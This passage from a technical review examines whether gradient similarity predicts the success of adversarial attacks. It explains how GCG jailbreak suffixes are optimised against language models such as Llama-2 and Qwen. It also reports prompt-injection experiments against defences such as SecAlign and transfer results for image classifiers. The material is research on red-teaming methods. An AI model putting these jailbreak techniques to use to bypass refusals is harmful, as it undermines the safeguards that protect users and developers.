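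The table gives results for five of the CIFAR-10 classifiers, with perturbations of up to 8/255 per pixel value. Lower accuracy means a more successful attack.

| Training | FGSM–PGD cosine | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| On PGD examples, 8/255 | 0.72 | 35.0% | 29.5% |
| On examples from another one-step attack, 16/255 | 0.22 | 57.0% | 3.0% |
| On FGSM examples, 8/255, a failed run | 0.07 | 73.0% | 0.0% |
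| Ordinary, 20 epochs | 0.29 | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, 100 epochs | 0.06 | 43.0% | 0.0% |

Among all the networks in the study, those with a lower cosine tended to have a larger gap between accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under stronger attacks. Gomes considered this cosine one of the two best measures tested. The other was the average cosine between the perturbations of successive PGD iterations, which was 0.59 for the network trained on PGD examples at 8/255 and 0.04 for the one with 100 epochs of ordinary training.

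Undefended networks also have low values, so a low value doesn't show that a defence masks gradients. Networks with similar values can also differ widely in how far FGSM falls behind PGD. The gap was 54 percentage points for the network with a cosine of 0.22 and 3 points for the one with a cosine of 0.29. FGSM fooled the second network on nearly every image even though its direction was far from PGD's, probably because the margins were very small. Gomes also warns that the values depend on the network's architecture, so each architecture needs a robust network for comparison.

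Gomes notes that Tramèr and colleagues had briefly mentioned the same cosine in earlier work. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked it in 2020 while training a classifier on FGSM examples. Within a single epoch, the classifier's accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0%, while its accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. The cosine between the gradients at an image and at a random nearby point dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 as this happened, and the FGSM–PGD cosine dropped with it. *ZeroGrad* (2021) found that, in the same kind of failure, FGSM and ten-step PGD perturbations differed in sign on 17.6% of coordinates before the collapse and on 48.5% after it, which is close to chance. The 2022 proposal to use the cosine as a general test for masking seems to have had little follow-up.

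The same comparison would be useful for language models. On Qwen2.5-3B, going from one step to ten with the true gradient nearly tripled the ASR, so the one-step and ten-step perturbations probably differ a good deal. If so, a surrogate's cosine with the gradient at the starting point measures agreement with only a rough guide to where a successful attack ends. Researchers studying multi-step attacks could instead compute the cosine between the final PGD perturbations from the surrogate and the true gradient, and check whether it predicts the ASR better than the cosine at the starting point.

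## Why do token-level attacks tolerate inaccurate gradients?

Token-level attacks such as GCG tolerate inaccurate gradients because they use the gradient only to choose which replacements to try. GCG measures the actual loss of each candidate before it changes the prompt, so a bad suggestion usually wastes no more than a forward pass. In tests by Ciosek and colleagues, GCG succeeded about as often with predicted gradients as with true ones. The evidence is mixed on how much the gradient helps at all. *May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets and colleagues, 2025) found that GCG did not significantly outperform a search that proposed random tokens. However, *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) found random proposals consistently worse in an experiment on Llama 3 8B.

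### How GCG builds a shortlist

Suppose the suffix has token a at some position, with embedding E_a, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to that embedding. GCG estimates how the loss would change if token v took its place:

estimated change = (E_v − E_a) · g.

GCG uses a first-order estimate of how much each token replacement would change the loss. The estimate can be inaccurate because a replacement moves the whole distance between two embeddings, and the attacker can't take a smaller step. In each round, GCG scores every possible replacement with one backward pass and shortlists the k tokens with the most negative estimates at each position. It then samples replacements from these shortlists, measures the loss for each, and keeps the one with the lowest loss.

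Ciosek and colleagues ran 25 rounds on a ten-token suffix, with k = 64. Llama-2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so each round has 320,000 possible replacements, of which 640 reach the shortlist.

Much of what cosine similarity measures has no effect on this shortlist. GCG ranks the tokens separately at each position, so the relative lengths of the gradients at different positions don't matter. Training a predictor on unit-length gradients, which could distort an FGM step, therefore does no harm here. The order of tokens within the shortlist doesn't matter either, because GCG chooses among them by measured loss.

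### A low cosine with a good shortlist

In this invented example, embeddings have two coordinates and GCG shortlists two of four tokens. The direction opposite the true gradient is (1, 3). Surrogate A gives (1, 0), with a cosine of 0.32, and surrogate B gives (−1, 3), with a cosine of 0.80. The table shows the drop in loss that each vector predicts.

| Token | Change in embedding | True gradient | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
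|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (4, 0) | 4 | 4 | −4 |
| Q | (3, 1) | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| R | (−2, 1) | 1 | −2 | 5 |
| S | (−3, 0) | −3 | −3 | 3 |

Ranking tokens by the true gradient gives a shortlist of Q and P. Surrogate A gives the same two tokens in the opposite order, but the attack would still pick Q after measuring the loss for each if the linear estimate were right. Surrogate B has a much higher cosine similarity to the true gradient than A does, yet its shortlist is R and S, the two worst tokens.

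The tokens differ mainly in their first coordinate, which B gets wrong. A's error is in the second coordinate, where the tokens differ little. In general, the correlation across the vocabulary between the estimates from a surrogate ĝ and those from the true gradient g at the same position is

correlation = (g · Σĝ) / √((g · Σg) × (ĝ · Σĝ)),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the token embeddings, which describes how widely they spread in each direction. If they spread equally in all directions, this is just the cosine. Otherwise, errors count for more in directions where the embeddings vary widely.

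### Shortlist recall and rank correlation

Two other measures fit GCG better than cosine similarity. Shortlist recall is the share of the most useful replacements, judged by the loss measured after each one, that appear on the surrogate's shortlist. Rank correlation compares the ordering of all the replacements by the surrogate's estimates with their ordering by measured loss. It is 1 if the orderings match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

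If the true gradient's estimates in the example are exact, surrogate A has a recall of 100% and a rank correlation of 0.8, while B has 0% and −0.6. Recall is more relevant to GCG, because rank correlation also depends on the order of the thousands of tokens that no shortlist would include.

A low recall can still be far better than chance. A shortlist of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 has an expected recall of 0.2%. Suppose the estimates from the surrogate and true gradients are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.4. The surrogate's shortlist then contains about 4% of the tokens on the true gradient's shortlist, or two or three out of 64, which is 20 times the number expected by chance.

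Computing exact recall takes 320,000 forward passes for a single ten-token suffix on Llama-2, but a random sample of replacements would give an estimate. Recall should be calculated against measured loss rather than the true gradient's shortlist, because the true gradient may itself rank replacements poorly over such long steps.

### Why a weak ranking may be enough

Picking the best of many candidates makes up for much of the error in the ranking. In a simple model of this effect, the actual loss reductions from all possible replacements follow a normal distribution and have a correlation of c with the gradient's estimates. GCG shortlists the top 0.2% by estimate, tries a number of candidates from the shortlist, and keeps the best. The table gives the best candidate's expected loss reduction, in standard deviations above the average for all replacements.

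| Correlation c | Best of 20 candidates | Best of 512 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random proposals) | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| 0.4 | 3.0 | 4.1 |

With 512 candidates, halving the correlation from 0.4 to 0.2 shrinks the reduction by only about 11%, whereas halving the cosine in an FGM attack halves the first-order gain. Even random proposals achieve about three quarters of the reduction obtained at c = 0.4. The gradient helps more when the attack tries fewer candidates.

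These reductions are relative to the average replacement, which may raise the loss. If it raises the loss by three standard deviations, the best of 512 random proposals leaves the loss roughly unchanged, while using a gradient with c = 0.4 still lowers it by about one standard deviation. An accurate gradient could therefore matter more late in an attack, when few replacements improve the suffix. Real loss changes may not follow a normal distribution, so the model illustrates the mechanism and doesn't predict success rates.

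### GCG with predicted gradients

Ciosek and colleagues replaced the true gradient in GCG with a predicted one and left the rest of the attack unchanged. The table shows the attack success rate on 320 HarmBench prompts and 100 JailbreakBench prompts.

| Model | Benchmark | True gradient | Predicted gradient | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | HarmBench | 49.4% | 50.9% | +5 prompts |
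| Llama-2-7B | HarmBench | 17.2% | 19.4% | +7 prompts |
| Qwen3-4B | HarmBench | 5.0% | 4.4% | −2 prompts |
| Qwen2.5-3B | JailbreakBench | 60.0% | 69.0% | +9 prompts |
| Llama-2-7B | JailbreakBench | 21.0% | 21.0% | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B | JailbreakBench | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0 |

Chance could easily explain all of the differences, but the results don't prove that the two gradients are equally good. If we treat the two sets of results as independent, a 95% interval for the difference on Qwen2.5-3B and HarmBench runs from about 6 points worse with the predicted gradient to 9 points better. Still, on the same model and benchmark, the predicted gradient had less than half the true gradient's success rate under FGSM and about a quarter of it under ten-step PGD.

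Qwen2.5-3B is the most informative of the three models because GCG achieved little on the other two. The token-level success rates may include prompts that the model would have answered without an attack. In the embedding-level experiments, the unperturbed Llama-2-7B already complied with 40 of the 320 HarmBench prompts and Qwen3-4B with 11. GCG with the true gradient succeeded on 55 and 16 prompts, respectively. If the models behaved the same way in both experiments, GCG added only 15 successes on Llama-2-7B and five on Qwen3-4B, which leaves little room to see any advantage from a more accurate gradient.

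The attack also ran for 25 rounds without the predicted gradient falling behind. GCG measures the loss in every round, so unlike PGD, it can reject bad suggestions. But the predictor also differed from the one in the embedding-level attacks. Ciosek and colleagues trained it on 16,640 HarmBench examples, made up of suffixes recorded during GCG attacks and randomly altered copies of them. It also predicted the gradients for all suffix positions together, using the hidden states at every position. They report no cosine similarity or sign agreement for this predictor, so it may have been more accurate than the embedding-level one. The results show that GCG works with these predicted gradients, but not how inaccurate a gradient it can tolerate.

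As a control, Ciosek and colleagues gave each prompt one suffix of random tokens. On HarmBench, this succeeded on 5.9% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B and 8.1% for Llama-2-7B. On JailbreakBench, the rates were 1% and 6%. Random text alone therefore doesn't explain GCG's success on Qwen2.5-3B. However, the control omits both the search and the gradient, so GCG's advantage over it could come entirely from measuring the loss of many candidates. They acknowledge that they didn't test GCG with random proposals and loss-based selection.

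### Searching without a gradient

Pandya and colleagues made this comparison in a different setting, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that a model processes, such as a web page. Two defences, StruQ and SecAlign, fine-tune models to ignore such instructions. The researchers wanted to know why GCG so rarely breaks SecAlign.

The experiment used 50 examples from the AlpacaFarm evaluation set, with an added instruction to print a fixed word. A guided search and an unguided search each optimised a 20-token suffix to make the model follow that instruction. At each position, the guided search drew its candidates from the 256 tokens with the best gradient scores, while the unguided search drew from 256 random tokens. Both started from the same random suffix, ran for 500 rounds, and measured the loss of 512 candidates per round.

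For each example, the researchers calculated the guided search's lowest loss minus the unguided search's lowest loss, so a negative difference favours the gradient. They repeated the comparison from up to five starting suffixes and averaged the differences. As they averaged more runs, the mean over the 50 examples went from 0.7 to −0.1 and then −0.2, while the standard deviation between examples fell from 8.4 to 3.5 and then 2.5. The large initial spread suggests that the starting suffix and other random choices affected a single run far more than the gradient did.

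A mean of −0.2 with a standard deviation of 2.5 gives a 95% interval of about −0.9 to 0.5. This rules out a large average advantage for the gradient but not a moderate one, since lowering the loss by 0.9 makes the target about 2.5 times as likely. Pandya and colleagues compared losses, not success rates, and don't specify which defended model they used. They suggest that the loss changes too irregularly for gradients to be a useful guide to distant tokens. That may be especially true of models trained to resist injected instructions, so the result doesn't necessarily apply to ordinary chat models.

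The gradient appears more useful in experiments on Llama 3 8B. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* replaces GCG's usual loss, which rewards a fixed opening, with an objective based on how harmful a judge finds the model's replies. On 50 HarmBench requests, the researchers combined three ways of proposing replacements (at random, with the gradient of the usual loss, and with the gradient of the new objective) with two ways of selecting one (the usual loss and the new objective). Random proposals had the lowest ASR under both selection rules. They concluded that the gradient is "somewhat informative".

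The choice of selection rule mattered more. Random proposals with the new objective beat standard GCG by a large margin, even though standard GCG used a true gradient. The gradient of the usual loss was also good enough when the attack used the new objective to choose the winner. It is a surrogate gradient in that case, because it is the derivative of a different score from the one the attack optimises. The researchers suspect it works because GCG tries 512 fairly diverse candidates in each round, more than it needs.

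These results can both be right, because how much the gradient helps depends on how rare improvements are among random replacements. If they are common, a search with 512 candidates finds some without a gradient. The two experiments also used different models and different measures of performance. Repeating them with 20 candidates per round would make any benefit from the gradient easier to detect. Li and colleagues found that GCG with the true gradient lost only six percentage points of ASR on Llama-2-7B-Chat when they cut the number of candidates from 512 to 20.

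Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, tested how well the gradient ranks token replacements. Their goal was to find text that strongly activates a chosen internal feature of the language model Gemma 2 2B, rather than to break a refusal. The replacements that improved the objective were spread almost uniformly through the gradient's ranking, close to what a random ranking would produce. Their method uses the gradient for only about half of its replacements and otherwise samples tokens that the model considers likely. The near-uniform spread is direct evidence that the true gradient can be a poor guide to single-token changes, but features of this kind are inactive on most text, so the gradient of a jailbreak loss may be more informative.

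*On the Hardness of Junking LLMs* (2026) describes a simple search that would suit the missing test on Qwen2.5-3B. It tries a batch of random tokens at each position in turn and keeps the best one only if it lowers the loss. For a fair comparison, GCG would need the same number of candidates and the same rule for accepting a replacement. If the random search also succeeded on about half of the HarmBench prompts, the equal results with true and predicted gradients would be weak evidence about the quality of the predictions.

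### Ranking replacements by cosine

One recent attack uses a cosine to build its shortlist and reports better results, which might seem to support cosine similarity as a measure of gradient quality. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TAO-Attack*, compute the cosine between the change in embedding that a replacement causes and the direction opposite the true gradient:

cos(E_v − E_a, −g).

This cosine compares a possible step with the true gradient, whereas the cosine used to judge a surrogate compares two gradients. The attack uses no surrogate. Its cosine differs from token to token, so it can rank tokens, but it doesn't measure how accurately a surrogate would approximate g.

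The ranking is meant to avoid tokens that score well only because they are far away. GCG's estimate is the product of the gradient's length, the distance between the embeddings and this cosine. If the gradient has length 1, a token at distance 2 with a cosine of 0.3 scores 0.6, and a token at distance 1 with a cosine of 0.5 scores 0.5. GCG ranks the distant token higher, although the linear estimate is less reliable over a longer step. If the loss has a second derivative of at most 0.1 along each step, the distant token is certain to lower the loss by at least 0.4, and the nearer one by at least 0.45.

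Xu and colleagues therefore keep the k tokens with the highest cosine at each position and sample from them, favouring those with the largest estimated reduction. As in GCG, the attack then chooses the candidate with the lowest measured loss. In a comparison that changed only how the attack chose its candidates, standard GCG had an ASR of 55% and needed 702 iterations on average, while the new ranking had an ASR of 65% and needed 620. A version of GCG with similar random sampling but no cosine ranking stayed at 55% and needed 687 iterations, so the sampling doesn't explain the gain. Tan and colleagues also sampled the shortlist at random, favouring tokens with better gradient scores, and sometimes accepted a suffix with a slightly higher loss. On Llama-3.2-1B, the ASR judged by GPT-4o was within the margin of error of standard GCG's.

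The gain from the cosine ranking may be small in absolute terms. The comparison appears to have used Llama-2-7B-Chat, and its success rates are all multiples of 5%, which would fit a test on only 20 requests. The difference between 55% and 65% would then be two requests. The complete attack improved much more, reaching 100% success, after the researchers also changed the loss to discourage refusals.

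If the gain is real, it is another reason to calculate shortlist recall from measured losses. A surrogate that reproduced GCG's usual shortlist exactly would have perfect recall against the true gradient, but it would still rank distant tokens above nearer ones that lower the loss more.

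## Does gradient similarity predict whether an attack transfers between models?

For image classifiers, gradient similarity predicts fairly well which of several surrogate models will transfer best to a given target. The success rate also depends on how smooth the models are, meaning how slowly their gradients change from one input to another, and attacks can transfer even between networks whose gradients are almost perpendicular. The cosine between two language models' input gradients is often undefined or meaningless, because the models usually have different tokens and unrelated embedding spaces.

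### Evidence that similarity matters

The first-order formula for FGM also applies to transfer attacks, so the cosine between the surrogate's and target's gradients gives the share of the possible gain that the attack achieves. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* calls the cosine only a relative measure of transfer, because the possible gain depends on the target.

The researchers tested this on classifiers that tell handwritten 8s from 9s, including support vector machines, logistic regression and small neural networks. They trained each target on 5,900 images and each surrogate on a different 5,900. For every pair, they averaged the cosine between the two models' gradients over the test images and compared it with two outcomes. The first was the correlation between the perturbation computed on the surrogate and the one computed on the target. The second was the target's error rate under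 the transferred attack, divided by its error rate under an attack computed on the target itself. Both outcomes rose with the cosine, and both relationships were statistically significant. Tests on a detector of malicious Android apps gave similar results.

The first result is weaker evidence than it seems because, for a linear classifier, the perturbation points along the gradient, so comparing perturbations is almost the same as comparing gradients. The second outcome is the better test because it measures how well the attack works. In the study's experiments on poisoning attacks, which corrupt a model's training data, some transferred attacks did more damage than attacks computed on the target. The linear formula can't account for those cases because a cosine can't exceed 1.

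*Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) provides more direct evidence because it deliberately varied gradient similarity. The experiment trained 16 pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten digits, pushing the input derivatives towards parallel in eight pairs and towards perpendicular in the other eight. The median transfer success rate was about 92% for the parallel pairs and 17% for the perpendicular pairs. The training might have changed other properties of the networks, but those changes alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

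### Surrogates at different stages of training

Miller and Vosoughi (2020), in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, tracked the cosine similarity between surrogate and target gradients as the surrogate trained. They trained networks with five architectures on CIFAR-10, saved a copy after each pass through the data, and used the copies to attack separately trained targets. The main attack took 20 sign-based steps with momentum, so each step kept part of the direction of earlier ones.

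For all 25 combinations of surrogate and target design, attacks tended to be more successful when the gradients were more similar. The correlations between gradient similarity and the target's accuracy after the attack ranged from −0.53 to −0.99. Squaring them shows that similarity accounted for 28% to 98% of the variation in accuracy.

Miller and Vosoughi then fitted one regression to all the targets:

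accuracy after attack = constant + 4.25 · curvature − 37.10 · similarity + 28.76 · similarity².

Curvature here measures how sharply the surrogate's gradient changes near an image, and each surrogate design has its own constant. All three coefficients are significant at p < .001. Since the regression predicts accuracy, the signs run opposite to those for attack success:

- The positive coefficient on curvature means that attacks from surrogates with more curvature transfer worse.
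- The negative coefficient on similarity means that attacks transfer better when the gradients are more alike.
- The positive coefficient on squared similarity means that each further increase in similarity helps less. It doesn't mean that similarity as a whole makes attacks transfer worse.

The size of the coefficients is harder to interpret. If similarity were an ordinary cosine, the two similarity terms together could lower accuracy by at most 12 points. With the constant of 27.49 for ResNet-18 surrogates, the predicted accuracy would never fall below 15%. Yet the best ResNet-18 surrogate reduced a target's accuracy to 2.2%. The variables were probably rescaled before fitting, so −37.10 may not be in percentage points per unit of cosine.

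The regression explains 68% of the variation in accuracy, but that includes variation explained by the constants for each design. The p-values are also likely too small, because copies of one network from neighbouring stages of training are not independent observations.

In many pairs, cosine similarity also hardly fell over the later part of surrogate training, even though the attacks became much less successful. Attacks from a ResNet-18 surrogate that stopped training early reduced a separately trained ResNet-18 to 2.2% accuracy, compared with 15.6% for attacks from the fully trained surrogate. On GoogLeNet, the figures were 5.6% and 26.6%. By contrast, curvature reached a local minimum at about the stage when attacks transferred best, for every architecture except MobileNetV2.

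### Transfer between nearly perpendicular gradients

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that attacks transferred between networks even when the cosine similarity of their gradients would suggest almost no transfer. The study compared five networks trained on ImageNet, using 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. For each pair of networks, the average cosine similarity between their gradients was between 0.01 and 0.04.

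The table shows each target's accuracy after a single FGM step computed on each surrogate, with the cosine similarity between the two networks' gradients in brackets. The step changed each pixel value by about 23.5 on average, on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Target | From ResNet-152 | From ResNet-101 | From ResNet-50 | From VGG-16 | From GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | – | 19% (0.04) | 25% (0.03) | 20% (0.02) | 25% (0.01) |
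| ResNet-101 | 13% (0.04) | – | 19% (0.03) | 16% (0.02) | 25% (0.01) |
| ResNet-50 | 13% (0.03) | 11% (0.03) | – | 15% (0.02) | 17% (0.01) |
| VGG-16 | 20% (0.02) | 23% (0.02) | 25% (0.02) | – | 19% (0.02) |
| GoogLeNet | 12% (0.01) | 13% (0.01) | 14% (0.01) | 7% (0.02) | – |

Every transferred attack fooled the target on at least 75% of the photographs. The size of the change alone doesn't explain this, because the five networks still had accuracies between 67% and 86% under random noise of about the same size.

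A cosine of 0.02 is small but well above chance, so the networks' gradients are slightly aligned. For images of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour channels, a common input size for such networks, two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.003 of zero.

Even these small cosines are useful for comparing surrogates on the same target. The surrogate with the lowest cosine was the worst, or tied for worst, on all three ResNets, and the one with the highest cosine was the best on GoogLeNet. The pattern didn't hold across targets. GoogLeNet had the lowest cosine with ResNet-152, yet attacks from ResNet-152 worked slightly better on it than on the other two ResNets. Random noise also disrupted GoogLeNet more than any other network. As expected of a relative measure, cosine similarity helps to choose a surrogate for one target but doesn't show which target is easiest to fool. With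 only 100 photographs, however, many of the differences between surrogates on the same target are too small to be reliable.

Transfer depended heavily on step size. Liu and colleagues also used an iterative attack that changed pixel values by only 1.2 to 1.6 on average. It fooled the surrogate every time, but the other networks classified 84% to 100% of the images correctly. The cosine at the original image is the same for both attacks, so it can't explain why only the large changes transferred well.

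The researchers also mapped the labels the networks predicted for altered versions of one photograph. Moving the image along VGG-16's gradient soon led to a wrong label, but so did moving it in the opposite direction, which should at first have made the correct label more likely. Both changed the label sooner than moving in a random direction. The researchers attribute the opposite direction's effect to nonlinearity, since the gradient changes dramatically over a large step. The regions in which the five networks gave the correct label had closely matching boundaries. Networks can therefore share weaknesses farther from the original image that aren't apparent from their gradients at that image.

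### Why smoothness matters

How reliable the cosine is as a guide depends partly on how fast the gradient can change. A model is β-smooth if moving the input by a distance r changes the gradient by at most β · r. For a β-smooth target, the actual gain from a step of length ε differs from the first-order gain by at most ½ · β · ε².

Suppose the target's gradient has length 10, the step has length 1 and the cosine is 0.02, so the first-order gain is 0.2. For a smooth model with β = 1, the actual gain lies between −0.3 and 0.7, so the low cosine rules out a large gain. For a less smooth model with β = 20, the actual gain can be anywhere from −9.8 to 10.2.

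*TRS* (2021) turns this reasoning into limits on the probability of transfer. For an attack that aims at a chosen label, its upper limit is

P(transfer) ≤ (L₁ + L₂) / (m − ε · B · (1 + √((1 + s) / 2)) − β · ε²).

L₁ and L₂ are the two models' average losses on ordinary inputs, and m is the smallest loss that either model assigns to the attacker's label before the attack. B is the largest gradient length, and s is the highest cosine between the two models' gradients at any input. The formula applies only if the denominator is positive.

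The square root is the cosine of half the angle between the two gradients. A step midway between them is equally aligned with both, and a step in any other direction is less aligned with at least one. If the gradients are perpendicular, the midway step has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so one perturbation may still fool both models. However, an attacker who sees only one gradient can't calculate the midway direction.

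Suppose, using invented numbers, that L₁ + L₂ = 0.2, m = 5 and ε · B = 1. For perfectly linear models, where β is 0, the limit is 6.1% if the gradients are perpendicular and 6.7% if they are parallel. If β · ε² is 2, the limits rise to 15% and 20%. In this example, making the models less smooth raises the limit far more than changing the cosine does.

The paper's lower limit has the form

P(transfer) ≥ C − k · √(1 − s′),

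where s′ is the lowest cosine at any input, and C and k depend on the step size, smoothness and error rates. When the models are less smooth, C falls and k rises, so a high cosine guarantees less. The researchers treat both constants as positive, but C combines the least favourable inputs for each model. For two identical models, the formula as printed makes C zero or negative, which means that it guarantees no transfer at all. The lower limit is useful for showing how the factors interact, but it is too loose to predict a success rate.

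Both limits also use the most extreme cosine over all inputs. An average such as Liu and colleagues' 0.02 can't simply take its place.

The experiments in *TRS* show what can go wrong when training controls only the cosine. *TRS* trained several networks as an ensemble and penalised similarity between their gradients. One variant also penalised long gradients at the training images. The full method penalised the longest gradients it could find near each image, which makes the networks smoother over a wider area. The table gives the ensemble's accuracy under attack, so higher is better.

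| Training penalty | MNIST, FGSM | MNIST, PGD | CIFAR-10, FGSM | CIFAR-10, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity only | 66.2% | 0.0% | 56.1% | 0.0% |
| Similarity and gradient length at the image | 91.2% | 73.4% | 35.8% | 0.5% |
| Similarity and gradient length nearby | 95.6% | 93.0% | 44.2% | 15.1% |

The FGSM and PGD attacks had the same size limit on each dataset (0.1 on MNIST and 0.02 on CIFAR-10), and PGD took 50 steps. On CIFAR-10, penalising similarity alone gave the best resistance to FGSM of the three but none to PGD, probably because FGSM uses only the gradient at the original image, where training had kept the networks' gradients dissimilar, while PGD can follow the gradients to images where they are similar.

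These attacks had full access to the ensemble, so the table doesn't measure transfer between separate models. The researchers did test transfer between networks within several ensembles. One of these, GAL, came from earlier work and was trained with a similar penalty on the cosine, but attacks on one of its networks still often fooled the others.

### When smoothness and similarity conflict

An attacker wants a surrogate that is smooth and has gradients similar to the target's, but improving one of these properties often worsens the other. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, studied surrogates trained on adversarial examples. As they allowed larger perturbations during training, the surrogates became steadily smoother, but their gradients became less similar to those of ordinary targets. Transfer success rose and then fell.

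In this series, attacks transferred best from networks trained on small perturbations. Choosing a surrogate by cosine alone would instead favour a network with no adversarial training, and choosing by smoothness alone would favour the one trained on the largest perturbations.

Zhang and colleagues think similarity falls because adversarial examples differ from natural images, so the surrogate learns from different data than the target. They explored this idea by trying four common ways of altering training data or labels, such as blending two images or cutting out part of one. All four lowered gradient similarity and made attacks transfer worse. Their effects on smoothness varied, so the experiments give some separate evidence that similarity matters.

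Zhang and colleagues also found that, beyond some point, more smoothing could make transfer worse. This qualifies the advice in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* to use strongly regularised surrogates because they are smoother. Zhang and colleagues got the best results by combining a training method that mainly improved smoothness with another that mainly improved similarity.

*TRS* can use smoothness for defence because it also makes the networks' gradients nearly perpendicular, so a step that fools one network does little to fool another. An ordinary surrogate's gradient is more closely aligned with the target's, and smoothness helps the attacker by keeping that shared direction useful over a longer distance.

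### Comparing gradients between language models

Two image classifiers can take the same pixels as input, so matching coordinates of their gradients refer to the same pixel value. Two language models share only the input text, and three differences between them can prevent a direct comparison of their gradients.

- **Tokenizers.** One model may split a suffix into ten tokens and another into thirteen. The gradients then have different numbers of positions, with no exact match between them.
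- **Embedding dimensions.** Llama-2-7B uses 4,096 numbers per token and Llama-2-13B uses 5,120. The two models split text in the same way, but the dot product of their gradients is still undefined.
- **Coordinate systems.** Even if the dimensions match, coordinate 17 in one model generally has nothing to do with coordinate 17 in another. Separate training runs arrange their embedding spaces differently.

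The last problem can make the cosine misleading even for models that behave identically. Suppose replacing one token with another changes a model's embedding by (1, 0), and the gradient of the loss is (2, 0). The predicted change in loss is 2. A copy of the model with the two coordinates of its embeddings swapped, and its weights rearranged to match, gives the same outputs. In the copy, the same replacement changes the embedding by (0, 1), and the gradient is (0, 2). The predicted change in loss is still 2, but the cosine between the two models' gradients is 0.

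A better comparison uses the predicted effects of token replacements. If two models share a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each gradient yields 32,000 predictions at every position. A researcher can correlate the two lists even if the models' embeddings have different dimensions, and reordering the embedding coordinates doesn't change the result. GCG uses the same predictions to shortlist replacements, so the correlation also shows whether the two models would suggest similar ones.

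If the tokenizers differ, the researcher can make the same small edits to the text and measure how much each edit changes each model's loss. This requires no gradients, but it does require the loss from both models, which many closed models don't provide.

The ordinary cosine is still meaningful for a model and its fine-tuned copy if fine-tuning has not changed the tokenizer and has barely changed the embeddings. Researchers could compare such pairs to test whether gradient similarity predicts transfer from an open model to a version with stronger refusals. The results would be weaker evidence about transfer between models that different developers trained from scratch.

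### Comparing internal representations

Researchers can also compare how two models represent the same prompts. One common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), avoids the problem of mismatched coordinates. The researcher runs n prompts through both models and takes one hidden state per prompt, for example at the last token. After subtracting each model's average hidden state, they calculate the dot product between every pair of prompts within each model. This gives two n × n tables, K and L, and

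CKA = (K · L) / (‖K‖ · ‖L‖),

where the dot product and lengths treat each table as one long vector. CKA is thus a cosine too, but it compares relationships between prompts, not directions in the input. Its value is high if prompts that are close together in one model are also close together in the other. The models can have different tokenizers and dimensions.

Such a measure might plausibly predict jailbreak transfer because, if two models distinguish harmful from harmless requests in similar ways, text that makes a request look harmless to one may do the same to the other. But CKA is not linked to the attack's score in the way that the first-order formula links the gradient cosine to it. For example, a model and a copy with extra refusal training could represent most prompts almost identically and still respond very differently to harmful ones.

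The experiments on image ensembles give one reason for caution about CKA. *TRS* compared its method with CKAE, which builds on CKA and was meant to make the networks in an ensemble more diverse. Under the same PGD attack on MNIST, the full TRS method kept 93.0% accuracy, while CKAE kept only 1.4%. The attack targeted the whole ensemble, so this result doesn't show how well CKA ranks surrogates, but it does suggest that making networks' internal representations less alike doesn't reliably stop one perturbation from fooling all of them.

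### How far the image results carry over

None of the experiments described in this section compares the gradients of two language models. Gradient similarity should still be only a relative measure for them, because this follows from the first-order formula. It can help to rank surrogates for one target but can't show how easy that target is to attack. For example, the GCG suffixes that Chao and colleagues computed on Vicuna succeeded far more often on GPT-3.5 than on GPT-4, and some of that gap may reflect how strongly each model refuses, regardless of how closely its gradients resemble Vicuna's.

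The numerical relationships are much less likely to carry over to language models. Image attacks add a small change to every pixel, whereas a transferred jailbreak has to consist of text. An embedding-level attack usually can't transfer, because its vectors have no meaning in another model's embedding space. A token-level attack makes large jumps between embeddings, so curvature probably matters more. GCG also chooses among its candidates by measured loss, so its final suffix depends on more of the surrogate's behaviour than the gradient alone.

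The attacker's goal also differs. In most of the image results, any wrong label counts as a success, while GCG optimizes for a particular opening. When Liu and colleagues used one surrogate to aim for a chosen label, another network gave that label to at most 4% of the images, but attacks of similar size that accepted any wrong label usually succeeded. Computing the attack on four networks at once, with somewhat larger changes to the images, raised the rate on the fifth network to between 11% and 46%.

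A jailbreak falls between a targeted and an untargeted attack, because a judge accepts many different harmful replies but not every change in the output. If jailbreaks behave more like targeted attacks, they may need closer gradient alignment to transfer than the image results suggest, where attacks transferred even though the gradients were nearly perpendicular.

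## How should a gradient-similarity measure be tested against attack results?

A good test would run surrogates with widely different cosines on the same prompts, tune each one separately, and compare the judge's verdicts prompt by prompt. The published experiments on language models don't meet this standard. They compare few surrogates and record few successes, and their judges make errors, so a match or mismatch between cosine similarity and attack success rate (ASR) is weak evidence for or against the measure.

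### Deciding what the measure should predict

A researcher may want to know which prompts an attack will succeed on, which surrogate will give the highest success rate, or which settings to use. Cosine similarity could predict one of these well and another poorly.

To test the measure across prompts, the researcher uses a single surrogate and records, for each prompt, the cosine and whether the attack succeeded. One useful summary is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher cosine than a randomly chosen failure. A useless measure has an AUC of 0.5 on average, but its AUC in any one sample varies by chance. If an attack succeeds on 37 of 294 prompts, that AUC will usually fall between 0.40 and 0.60. With 11 successes in 50 prompts, the range widens to 0.30 to 0.70.

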